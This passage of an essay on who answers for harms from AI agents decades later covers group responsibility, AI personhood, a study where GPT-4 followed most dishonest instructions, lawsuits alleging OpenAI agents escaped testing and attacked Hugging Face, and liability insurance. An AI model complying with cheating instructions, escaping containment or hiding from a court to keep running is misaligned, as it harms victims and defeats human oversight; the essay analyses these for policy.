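Another solution is to hold the group responsible. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* notes that collective responsibility can mean that each member of a group has some responsibility, or that the group itself is responsible as a single agent. Only the second could fill a gap that remains after we have blamed every individual. Tibebu and Shemtaga propose something similar, giving shares to coalitions of participants. They also accept that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome.

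In *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?*, Giubilini and Levy (2018) set two conditions a group must meet for its responsibility to be genuinely collective. The group must have an identity, intentions and actions of its own, and these must exist because of what its members intend and do. They conclude that only people engaged in a joint action meet both conditions. A company may well be responsible, but in their view it is responsible as a very large individual would be, not collectively.

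On either account, we can blame the developer as a company. It is much harder to blame the whole chain behind the water software. The data supplier may never have heard of the plant, and the toolmaker sold its simulator to thousands of customers. They had contracts with other companies in the chain but no common project.

People who never acted together can still each be to blame for a harm they could have prevented together. In an example from *Being implicated*, a beam pins a man to the floor of a collapsed house. Three passers-by, unaware of one another, hear him calling and walk on because the weather is bad. Lifting the beam would have taken two of them, so none could have saved him alone. It still seems fitting to be indignant with each of them about his death. Similarly, if the data supplier knew that the old programs failed in droughts, the toolmaker knew that its simulator included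 no droughts, and both ignored requests to share what they knew, the residents could reasonably resent both.

The main objection to collective responsibility is that it lets individuals escape blame. Thompson argues that if we hold only the organisation responsible, we have to treat all its members as equally blameworthy or excuse them all, whatever each did. The commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 deliberately avoided blaming individuals. One of its chairs later explained that a list of "bad actors" would have torn the commission apart. Thompson finds this understandable, but thinks a report that ignores individual responsibility is a poor guide for future officials. Fining an AI developer thirty years after it released a system would have a similar weakness, because the fine would fall mostly on shareholders who had nothing to do with the release.

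This is a good objection to blaming only the group, though organisations can still pay compensation and change how they work. Thompson would keep those sanctions and also give named people the job of finding and correcting faults in how the organisation works. If they neglect that job, we know whom to blame for the neglect, even if many people contributed to the eventual disaster. They need to know the organisation well and be independent of the people they oversee, which is difficult because the people who know most are usually insiders. Thompson admits the irony that his solution to the problem of having many contributors involves adding more.

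An AI developer could appoint someone to track the software its agents have written and warn the plants that use it. Such a person might have prevented the illness in the town. But Thompson's overseers work within organisations, while the water software passed through several companies. Few people stay in one job for thirty years, so each company would also have to replace anyone who left, and find someone outside to take over if it closed.

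## Whether an AI system can answer for what it does

Thirty years after the release, the companies behind the water software may have closed and their engineers retired, but the agent that wrote it could still be running. Unlike leaded petrol or CFCs, which nobody proposed holding responsible for the harm they did, an AI agent can describe what it did, follow an instruction to stop and, in principle, pay from an account it controls. Some philosophers and lawyers therefore think it could bear some responsibility itself.

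One proposal is to make some AI systems legal persons, which can own property, make contracts and appear in court in their own name. A company is a legal person, although it has no mind apart from those of the people who run it. So a legislature could make an AI system liable for damage without deciding whether it is conscious. It is harder to decide whether the system could also be to blame, because blame requires an agent that can respond to reasons.

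### The view that only humans can answer

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for repairing any damage they cause. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and two legal scholars argued later that year that legislators could do this but shouldn't. They feared that people would use robots as liability shields. An owner could give a risky job to a robot with little money in its account and leave the robot liable for any damage.

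Bryson and her co-authors pointed to the International Tin Council, which a group of governments set up to control the price of tin. It borrowed heavily and ran out of money in 1985. When its creditors sued the governments, the House of Lords ruled that the debts belonged to the council alone. Courts can sometimes hold a company's owners liable for its debts, but they rarely do, and with a robot there may be nobody else to hold liable.

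Pope Leo XIV reached a similar conclusion in a speech to AI experts at the Vatican on October 30, 2026. He called machines "tools, not persons", as Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’* reported, and said that giving them legal personhood could hide human responsibility and leave victims facing "a faceless entity". In *A valuable tool that requires vigilance*, he adds that AI systems have no moral conscience and do not know from within what responsibility means. He accepts that developers only partly understand how these systems work but, like many of Matthias's critics, still holds people responsible for them.

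The worry about liability shields applies whatever AI systems are like, since even a conscious robot couldn't pay damages if it had no money. The Pope's point depends on whether AI systems have a conscience, and it counts against blaming them more than against making them liable, since companies pay damages without having a conscience of their own.

### Correction without blame

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, distinguish being a moral agent from being responsible. They count something as an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its state without a stimulus, and can change the rules by which its state changes. They call an agent morally good if everything it does stays within a limit people have set, and evil if anything it does exceeds that limit. They don't require free will or feelings, so animals and organisations can qualify too.

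On this account, the agent that wrote the water software could be the source of a moral wrong without deserving blame. People could respond by repairing it, disconnecting it or deleting it. This is sensible, because we don't have to settle whether a machine has a mind before we switch it off. But deleting the agent would not compensate the residents or remove its code from the water plants.

The test for evil is also too strict for a system that acts very often. If an agent has a one in a million chance of breaking the limit each time it acts, its chance of doing so at least once in a million actions is

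1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Almost any widely used model would count as evil, including one that makes far fewer mistakes than the people it replaces.

In *Faultless responsibility*, Floridi later considered harms that arise from a network of people and programs, none of whose individual acts is wrong. He proposed that everyone and everything in the network that helped cause the harm should by default bear full responsibility for it, whatever they intended. This gives all of them a reason to prevent the next harm, if they can learn of their responsibility and respond to it. The data supplier could do that, but an agent that stopped running when it finished the job could not.

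### Personhood as a set of duties

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at the AI company Google DeepMind treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies assign for practical reasons, and don't ask whether an AI system really is a person. They argue that a society could give an AI system part of the bundle without the rest. For example, an agent might be able to make contracts and have a duty to pay for damage but have no right to vote.

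The main example is an agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers. Its owner dies, the agent keeps running, and years later it causes harm. Requiring every agent to have a human owner would not solve the problem, because this one had an owner. Other owners may hide behind shell companies. Such an agent need not be criminal. People might trust it to settle a certain kind of dispute and keep using it after its owner dies, until the agent or the world around it changes.

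Leibo and colleagues compare an AI agent to a ship. Shipowners are often far away or hard to identify, so maritime law lets a claimant sue the ship itself. If nobody appears in court to defend it, the court can sell the ship and pay the claimant from the proceeds. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could similarly seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software.

The comparison with a ship is weaker than it seems, because a ship is valuable and unique, whereas a copy of a program may be worth nothing. English judges also no longer treat the ship as the real defendant. In 1997 the House of Lords held that a claim against a ship is in substance a claim against its owners. So a court can seize a thing to pay for harm without treating it as a person.

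Some US states have passed laws against AI personhood, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024. These laws prevent owners from avoiding liability by treating an AI as a legal person, but they don't identify who is responsible when an agent has no owner.

### Money and something to lose

An agent needs money to pay for harm. Leibo and colleagues suggest adapting the *peculium* of Roman law, a separate fund that a slave owner could give a slave to trade with. The owner's liability for the slave's dealings was limited to the fund. An AI agent might likewise need registered capital or insurance before it could do business.

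Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 million of damage, and its owner has put $1 million in its fund. The expected damage is $1 million a year, but the owner can expect to lose only $10,000 a year. The owner could therefore profit from an agent that earns $50,000 a year, even though its expected damage is twenty times that. Bryson feared this kind of liability shield. A larger fund would help, but nobody can work out the right size for a harm that has no known limit.

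Leibo and colleagues also cite an argument by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein that AI systems with property would have something to lose, so the threat of a penalty could deter them. This might work on an agent that needs money to pay for its servers, but it would be less likely to work on one that a developer has trained only to finish its tasks, regardless of what it loses. Making the threat effective is also risky, because an agent that obeys the law to keep running has the same reason to hide from a court that would switch it off.

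Human executives have more to lose than an AI agent, including their freedom, but a threat to fine or imprison them can't be carried out if they die before the harm appears. A long-lasting AI agent would at least still exist at that point.

### Explanation and change

The residents of the poisoned town would also want to know why the agent wrote faulty code. The agent could give them an explanation, but even a fluent explanation may be false. Unlike with a human engineer, investigators could restart the agent just before the fault and vary what it sees, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, if the developer has kept the model and a record of its work.

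That method may explain the fault better than any engineer's memory could after thirty years. But people, not the agent, would be giving the explanation, so the method gives them no reason to treat the agent as answerable. It also depends on the developer having kept the model, and keeping it is a human duty.

Leibo and colleagues think that penalties can reform an agent by giving it feedback, much as training does. But a fine doesn't change a model's parameters. Someone has to retrain the model, or the agent has to remember the fine and act differently because of it. If the agent has no owner, it is unclear who would retrain it or check that the change had worked.

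### Copies and new versions

It may also be hard to say which AI system should answer. Suppose a developer ran a million copies of the same model, and one of them wrote the faulty code. The others had the same tendency to make the mistake but never made it. The developer should correct all of them to prevent another fault, but a court that wanted to punish the culprit would have to identify the copy that wrote the code, which may have stopped running soon afterward.

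Leibo and colleagues try to avoid this difficulty by distinguishing an agent from its underlying model. They define an agent as also including its own history, data, tools and code, so an official registrar could give it a permanent identity. The registrar would also have to stop a penalised agent from copying itself and registering under a new name, the way dishonest directors sometimes close one company and open another.

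An AI agent that can abandon its identity and register a new one will never lose more than the cost of starting again. If that means giving up a $5,000 deposit and paying $1,000 to register, a $1 million fine deters it no more than a $6,000 fine. Leibo and colleagues therefore suggest larger deposits, permanent records of which agent created which, and probation for new agents.

They describe two ways to enforce this. Under a system based on individuals, an agent that did harm would lose its registration, and other agents would refuse to deal with it, much as medieval courts declared people outlaws. Under a system based on relationships, every agent would need a supervisor and a place in an organisation, and those that had failed to watch a harmful agent would share the penalty. The second system would make it harder for an agent to start again, because someone would have to vouch for the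 new copy, but it could also penalise agents that had done nothing wrong.

Both systems rely on the companies that supply the underlying models to check registrations. Leibo and colleagues make the large assumption that those companies are already accountable. If they are, a company can often answer for at least part of what an agent does. Open-weight models also weaken both systems, because an outlawed agent could run on its own copy of a model without asking any company for access.

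Leibo and colleagues are right that telling a victim only humans can answer for harm does not help if no human can be found. But a legislature could meet much of the victim's need without creating a new legal person, by requiring developers or owners to pay into a fund managed by independent trustees. The fund would survive both the owner's death and the agent's deletion. The trustees could pay the residents, and a court could remove trustees who neglected their duties.

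### Whom people blame

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, tested whether people already hold AI systems responsible. They ran two online experiments, each with about 200 Americans, using 100 real cases from Broward County, Florida, where a program had scored defendants' risk of reoffending. In one experiment, an AI program or a human advised a judge on bail, and in the other, an AI program or a human judge made the decision.

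Each participant read eight cases, four with an AI program and four with a human, and learned whether the defendant had committed another crime. They then rated statements about the program or the human from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). The table shows the ratings for humans minus the ratings for AI programs, so a positive number means that participants agreed more strongly with the statement about the human. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

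| Statement about the program or human | Advisers | Decision-makers |
|---|---|---|
| Has the authority | 0.75* | 0.89* |
| Has the necessary skills | 0.65* | 0.80* |
| Has the task | 0.33* | 0.28* |
| Should ensure a good result | 0.28* | 0.21* |
| Should justify the advice or decision | 0.17* | −0.02 |
| Caused the outcome | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Deserves blame | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Deserves praise | 0.13 | 0.46* |
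| Should compensate those harmed | 0.12 | −0.05 |

Participants thought that humans had a greater duty beforehand, but blamed humans and AI programs about equally afterwards. This is odd if blame follows from failing in a duty. Lima and colleagues suggest that people start from who caused the outcome, and participants judged that humans and AI programs caused it to a similar degree. Participants agreed most strongly that whoever gave the advice or made the decision should justify it.

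The similar ratings for blame don't show that people think an AI program is as blameworthy as a human. Blame and compensation received the lowest ratings for both, and experiments of this size could miss a small difference. The participants were also younger and more liberal than Americans in general. More importantly, they rated only the adviser or the decision-maker, so someone who agreed that the program deserved blame might have blamed its developer more.

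In an earlier experiment, in 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues described fatal accidents in which a human and an automated system shared control of a car, and asked people to divide the blame. When only the human or only the machine made a mistake, people blamed that one more. When both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less. This supports Longo's warning that people tend to blame the operator nearest the system.

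### What people ask AI systems to do

People may also behave differently when a machine acts for them. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants rolled a die ten times in private and reported the results. They earned one cent for every point reported, so they could make more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves and others had a machine do it.

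In the first experiment, with 597 participants, about 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest, compared with about 75% of those who had to tell the machine exactly what to report for each roll and about 50% of those who chose example data to train it. Among those who only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose honesty. A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave similar results.

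Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions let people profit from a lie without telling the machine to lie. This is plausible, though their questions about participants' moral emotions produced no clear pattern. Participants who turned the dial to profit could foresee roughly what the machine would do, so the vagueness is a poor excuse.

In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human or an AI model. They asked humans and AI models for about the same amount of cheating in the die game. In a tax game, they wanted AI models to declare 82.9% of their income and humans to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

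Humans and models differed much more in how often they complied with the instructions. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, humans followed 42% of the fully dishonest instructions in the die game, while GPT-4 followed 93%. In the tax game the figures were 26% and 61%. Many of the humans gave up a possible bonus to stay honest. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced the models' cheating the most. All the models that Köbis and colleagues tested are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

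A human assistant who refuses to cheat is a check on the employer, and replacing the assistant with a compliant model removes that check. This gives some support to Bryson's fear. If people already ask for more dishonesty when they can leave the details to a machine, a law that also let the machine bear the liability might encourage them further. The evidence is limited because participants could earn at most 60 cents from the die game and nobody risked a lawsuit.

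Experiments like these can show where people are likely to place blame and which arrangements tempt them to cheat, but not who ought to answer. They are more relevant to Leibo and colleagues' view that personhood is a community's choice than to the Pope's view that machines lack what responsibility requires. But even a community that is free to choose can choose badly. Lima's participants were about as willing to make an AI program pay compensation as they were to make a human pay it, although the program had no money.

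## How the law limits liability for distant harm

An AI program without money can't compensate anyone, so the residents of the poisoned town would have to claim against a company. They might not need to prove that the company was at fault. But courts and legislatures rarely impose liability indefinitely, and most of the limits they have set would hurt the claims of people who fall ill thirty years after a release.

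### Harm that is too remote

In 1951 the crew of a ship called the *Wagon Mound* spilled furnace oil into Sydney harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, a spark set it alight, and the fire badly damaged the wharf. In 1961 the Privy Council in London, then Australia's final court of appeal, ruled that the wharf's owners could not claim for the fire, because nobody could reasonably have expected that oil to burn on water. People can take precautions only against harms they have some reason to expect, and the judges thought it unjust to hold someone liable for everything that followed from a small act of carelessness.

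Five years later the owners of two ships damaged in the same fire won their case. Their evidence suggested that the ship's engineer should have known there was a small risk of fire. The Privy Council held that a reasonable person would not ignore even a small risk if the damage could be great and preventing it would cost nothing. A developer that left out a cheap safeguard against a serious danger would find it hard to argue that this decision did not apply.

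Courts also worry about harm that is foreseeable but has no obvious limit. In 1931 New York's highest court heard a case against a firm of accountants that had carelessly approved the accounts of an insolvent rubber importer. A lender had relied on the accounts and lost money. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo would not let the lender sue for carelessness, since accountants might then be liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

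This fear is one reason that courts seldom compensate people who have lost money but suffered no injury or damage to property. A gas field near Los Angeles leaked for almost four months from October 2015. Thousands of households moved out, and local shops lost their customers. California's Supreme Court decided in 2019 that the shops could not claim for lost business alone, partly because it saw no sensible way to limit such claims once it allowed them. A faulty AI model could lose millions of businesses a little money each, so AI developers probably benefit from this rule more than most companies do.

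Another New York case concerned harm that passes from one generation to the next. In 1959 a pregnant woman took DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriages. Her family claimed that the drug damaged her daughter's reproductive system, which caused her granddaughter's premature birth in 1981 and the cerebral palsy that followed. New York had made it unusually easy to sue over exposure to DES in the womb. But in *Enright v Eli Lilly* (1991) its highest court rejected the granddaughter's claim, because the effects might continue for generations and the court thought it had to keep liability manageable.

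If the family was right about the cause, the granddaughter's injury was as real as her mother's. The court was deciding how many claims the legal system and the drug companies could handle, so its decision is poor evidence about who was responsible.

### The European rules on defective software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive that left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive explicitly covers software, and its preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. Manufacturers are strictly liable for defective products, meaning a victim doesn't have to prove carelessness.

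The directive makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a developer to disclose evidence, and if the developer refuses, the court will presume that the product was defective unless the developer proves otherwise. In very complex cases, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the AI system works internally. Companies can't limit this liability by contract, and national governments can't cap it.

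The directive also allows only human beings to claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data. It doesn't cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial losses. It also excludes the loss of data that people use for work, because the EU feared too many lawsuits. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. That could protect a university that publishes a model's weights, though a company that built the model into a product would still be liable.

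Under EU product liability law, a victim has three years to sue from when she learned, or should have learned, of the harm, the defect and who is liable. She must also sue within ten years of the product reaching the market, or within 25 years if her injury was slow to appear. The EU reasons that products age and safety standards rise, so it would be unreasonable to hold manufacturers liable forever. Without a deadline, companies would also need to keep records and insurance for everything they had ever sold.

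If the poisoned town were in Europe, its claim against the developer would have expired under the ten-year limit twenty years before anyone fell ill. The 25-year deadline for injuries that develop slowly would not apply, because the residents were healthy until the fault appeared. Substantially modifying the software starts a new ten-year period. But a company that modifies a product isn't liable for defects in the parts it didn't change, and this fault was in the oldest layer of the code.

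The residents might do better to claim for the contaminated water itself. The EU counts water as a product, and this water had only just reached them, so the local water company would probably be strictly liable even though the fault entered its software many years earlier. The residents would then be compensated, but the developer would owe them nothing.

Manufacturers can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. What the company itself knew doesn't matter. Under a rule like this, the makers of CFCs would have had a good defence until 1974, when scientists worked out what the gases did to ozone. The usual argument for the defence is that no company can guard against a danger that science has not found. The EU lets member states refuse the defence for particular kinds of product if they can justify this in the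 public interest.

Under this defence, a manufacturer has to keep up with new knowledge for as long as it controls the product, which includes any time it can still supply updates. A developer that runs an AI model on its own computers therefore has to follow new research into the model's defects. A developer that publishes the weights and stops supporting them could argue that only the scientific knowledge available when it did so matters. If courts accepted this argument, the defence would have the odd effect of rewarding developers for giving up control.

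The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims in which the victim does have to prove fault. In some cases it would have let courts presume that a company's fault had caused what its AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, takes the two directives as signs that lawmakers recognise a gap in liability for AI, but notes that the debate has mostly stayed within national borders. If a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model and the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the company may well be liable at home. It remains unsettled whether the American developer is liable too.

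### Companies that cannot pay

A company's shareholders can normally lose only what they paid for their shares. Legislatures adopted this rule, called limited liability, in the nineteenth century so that people could invest in risky ventures such as railways without risking their homes. Under this rule, victims can usually collect no more than the company's assets and insurance.

Managers can still be liable for their own wrongdoing, though no executive is rich enough to pay for a large disaster. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT, accusing him of "reckless and willful conduct", according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. Two of the suit's ten counts are for product liability.

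Companies have run out of money to pay for harms that take years to appear. Johns-Manville, once the largest American maker of asbestos products, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because it expected more claims than it could pay. For years, the trust that took over those claims has paid only a small fraction of each claim's value.

Like the owner of an AI agent with too small a fund, a company with limited assets has too little reason to be careful. Suppose that a developer worth $100 billion releases a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is

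0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

but the developer can't lose more than it has, so its expected liability is only

0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion

Suppose a $2 billion safeguard would halve the risk. It would prevent $5 billion of expected harm but save the developer only $500 million in expected liability. A developer that cared only about money would not buy it.

In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, the American law professor Gabriel Weil writes that if an AI system killed a million people, the compensation would bankrupt the company that made it. The company would then have no financial reason to care how much worse the disaster became.

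Delay weakens the incentive even for a company that can pay. If a company discounts future costs by 10% a year, a $10 billion payment due in thirty years is equivalent to paying about $570 million today. The managers who decide on the release will probably have retired by then.

### Weil's punitive damages

Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He would make developers strictly liable, as American law already does for people who keep wild animals or blast with dynamite. He would also have courts collect for the large disasters in advance, by making developers pay punitive damages on top of the victim's actual loss when an AI system causes a smaller harm related to a possible disaster. As *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement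 Punitive Damages* explains, developers should expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause.

In the example, the developer's expected liability is $9 billion less than the expected harm. Suppose that the same weakness in its model also creates a 30% chance of a smaller accident, in which an agent escapes from a test and damages one company's computers. To make up the difference, a court would have to award $30 billion in punitive damages for the smaller accident. Leaving aside the victim's own loss, the developer would then expect to pay

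0.3 × $30 billion + 0.01 × $100 billion = $10 billion

A safeguard that halved both risks would now save the developer $5 billion, so it would be worth buying for $2 billion.

The method works only if smaller accidents are fairly common. If the chance of one were below 9%, the necessary award would exceed the developer's entire $100 billion. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability works poorly for a disaster that is unlikely to give any warning. He also accepts that it can't make a leading developer pay for harm that rivals cause by hurrying to catch up.

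American courts might not allow such awards. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's compensation would rarely be constitutional. If the smaller accident caused $100 million of damage, Weil's award would be 300 times the compensation.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, raises the constitutional problem and adds several practical ones. It may be hard to find smaller harms related to the disasters, and different courts would estimate the relationship very differently. A company might also decide that good lawyers are a better investment than safety.

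Perhaps the most serious problem is that a developer could prevent the smaller accidents without making a disaster less likely. For example, it might close the one route its agents used to escape from a test but do nothing about their tendency to look for others. Weil concedes this danger in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and would make the award depend heavily on how much preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. That seems the right thing to measure, but a jury would struggle to estimate it when AI researchers disagree about how large that risk is.

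Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think that liability should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate advanced AI properly. Weil replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability deals directly with the main problem, that developers impose risks on other people. Weil has a point when a company knows much more about its model than any regulator does. The case for regulation is stronger when the first accident could be catastrophic.

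Trout would instead charge developers before anything goes wrong. The government would promise to cover their liability for disasters and collect a fee for each large training run, based on the estimated risk. The estimates would come from a survey of experts, including the developers. Respondents would earn more for answers that proved more common than other respondents had predicted, which in theory rewards honesty.

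A fee collected in advance has an advantage over damages, because the government keeps the money even if the developer later goes bankrupt. But honest experts may still be wrong, and forecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed widely about the largest risks. The size of the fee would therefore depend heavily on which experts the government asked.

### Nuclear insurance

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s, when private companies did not want to build reactors if a single accident could ruin them. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, and its protection for newly licensed reactors now runs until the end of 2065.

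The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that reactor owners bear all liability to the public and must give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation. They then cannot argue that victims waited too long, provided the victims sue within three years of discovering the injury and its cause. The Act has no final deadline like Europe's, which makes it better suited to illnesses that develop slowly.

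Each nuclear site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor:

95 × $158 million ≈ $15 billion

A possible 5% surcharge would bring the total, including the private insurance, to about $16.3 billion. The owners' liability stops there, and Congress decides whether to pay any more. Each reactor's owner has to contribute at most $24.7 million a year, so collecting the full amount would take over six years.

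The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost insurers only about $71 million, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The insurers were helping families before the evacuation finished, and some families later returned money they had not needed. But the system has not yet had to cover a very large accident. The Congressional Research Service notes that damages to the public from the Fukushima disaster have exceeded $90 billion, while the liability limit for a similar accident at three American reactors would be $47.8 billion. Critics therefore regard the limit as a hidden subsidy.

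*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar system for AI. Only developers of the most advanced models would be strictly liable for catastrophes, and the law would cap their liability and require them to insure against it. Compulsory insurance would replace an uncertain future cost with a definite present one, which matters because the most successful developers may be those that most underestimate the risks. Trout argues that a cap far above $200 billion would probably lead developers to build less without making them more careful.

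Insurers might also make AI companies safer. Nuclear insurers employ engineers who inspect reactors, and the nuclear industry has its own safety body. That body once told a power company's board and the regulator about warnings the company's managers had ignored, and two senior executives lost their jobs as a result.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also takes Price-Anderson, the American nuclear liability law, as a model. The government would cover losses beyond what insurers and the AI industry could bear, and in exchange it could demand better security, more openness or a share of the premiums. This would be a firmer commitment than Price-Anderson contains, because that law requires Congress to consider further payments but doesn't specify where the money would come from.

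AI would be harder to insure than nuclear power. Five AI companies could match the nuclear industry's $15 billion by promising $3 billion each, but covering a $1 trillion disaster would take $200 billion each. After an accident at one reactor, the owners of the other 94 can still pay, whereas several AI companies' models might share a weakness and fail at the same time. An insurer also can't inspect every copy of a published model the way it can inspect a reactor for forty years.

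Tran asks why taxpayers should support a private technology that, unlike vaccines or low-carbon energy, may not provide a clear public good. Compensating for harm that crosses borders would also require an international agreement. The US belongs to one for nuclear accidents, but that agreement would add at most about $57 million in compensation for an accident in the United States. Tran doubts that countries competing over AI would agree to anything much more generous.

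### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, a harm that was neither distant nor very large. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI knew its models "do not behave predictably".

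These allegations support each other, because a developer that knows its agents are skilled at hacking and behave unpredictably has good reason to expect some attack if they get out. The state doesn't need to show that OpenAI could have predicted which company its agents would attack. California also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court agrees with the state, any developer will find it harder to use a model's unpredictability as a defence.

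According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state claims that OpenAI broke its unfair competition law, partly by making misleading statements about safety. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms or endangers a considerable number of people. California wants the court to order safer practices, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 on each defendant for each violation.

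The penalties would depend on what the court counts as a violation. They would total $400,000 if it counted 80 incidents against the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, and $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled customers against just one of them. Weil would want the court to consider the chance of a later disaster, which neither figure reflects. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

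OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI company has found (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). That may be a fair complaint about whom California chose to sue, but it weakens any claim that the problem was unforeseeable. As of November 17, no court had ruled on the allegations.

A victory for California would not show who pays for harm that appears after thirty years, because OpenAI learned of this attack within days and the victim is known. The court order may matter more than the money, because it could change how OpenAI tests its models before they harm anyone else.

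### Bills to widen or narrow liability

Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or had another cause. The law therefore prevents companies from using Matthias's responsibility gap as a complete excuse, but it does not make them liable for everything their systems do.

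Some proposals would expand liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let people sue over defective designs. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* proposes making it a crime for developers to cause public harm or systemic risks, even unintentionally. A company can't pay more than it has, whether in fines or damages, but a prosecutor might be able to act on a risk before it turned into a disaster.

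In 2026 an Illinois bill, SB 3444, proposed to shield developers of advanced models from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of a hundred people. To qualify, a developer would have to publish safety reports and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill. Congress also protected nuclear companies, but it required them to give up legal defences and pay into a fund for victims, whereas publishing safety reports does not compensate anyone.

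### Effects that no payment can reach

Legislatures could remove some of the obstacles to compensation. They could allow claims after thirty years, require developers to pay into a fund, or abolish the defence for undiscoverable defects. They could also help people who can't prove what made them ill. Suppose a chemical raises the number of cancers in a town from 100 to 120. Each patient has only a one in six chance of being ill because of the chemical, so under the usual standard of proof none of them would win. A court could instead award each of the 120 patients a sixth of the damages.

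Compensation is harder when a change causes no loss to anyone in particular. If engineers gradually forget how to run a water plant without AI, everyone who drinks the water is less safe, but no individual has a claim.

Compensation also has to come from someone the disaster has not ruined. A government can compensate a poisoned town by taxing the rest of the country, and rich countries could help pay for a disaster in a poor one. If a disaster destroyed most of the world's economy, nobody would have enough money left to pay. Trout admits that governments could not pay for human extinction either.

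Finnveden and colleagues describe an AI-enforced regime that could last for millions of years. The people living under it would be alive to sue, and the developer might still be rich enough to pay damages, but the claimants would need a court that the regime did not control.

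## Deciding before release when effects cannot be foreseen

Blame and compensation come after a harm, and for the longest-lasting effects they may come too late or reach nobody. That leaves the developer's duty before release, when it knows least about the effects.

### Giving the worse forecast more weight

Hans Jonas, whose imperative asks people not to endanger the future of human life, knew that forecasts of a technology's effects would conflict. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, he argued that when the stakes are high enough, people should give more weight to the bad forecast than to the good one. Evolution can survive its mistakes because it works in small steps, he wrote, but technology's steps are too large for that. A technology also gathers momentum, so people are freest to refuse it at the beginning. Jonas also held that nobody may gamble with everything that other people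 have. He made an exception for a leader who risks a whole nation to prevent something even worse, but not to make life better.

Most of what AI companies promise, such as new medicines and greater wealth, would make life better, but on Jonas's view these benefits couldn't justify gambling with humanity's survival. A company that says it must build AI before a more dangerous rival does is appealing to his exception for gambles that prevent something worse, so it needs good evidence that letting the rival build it first would be worse.

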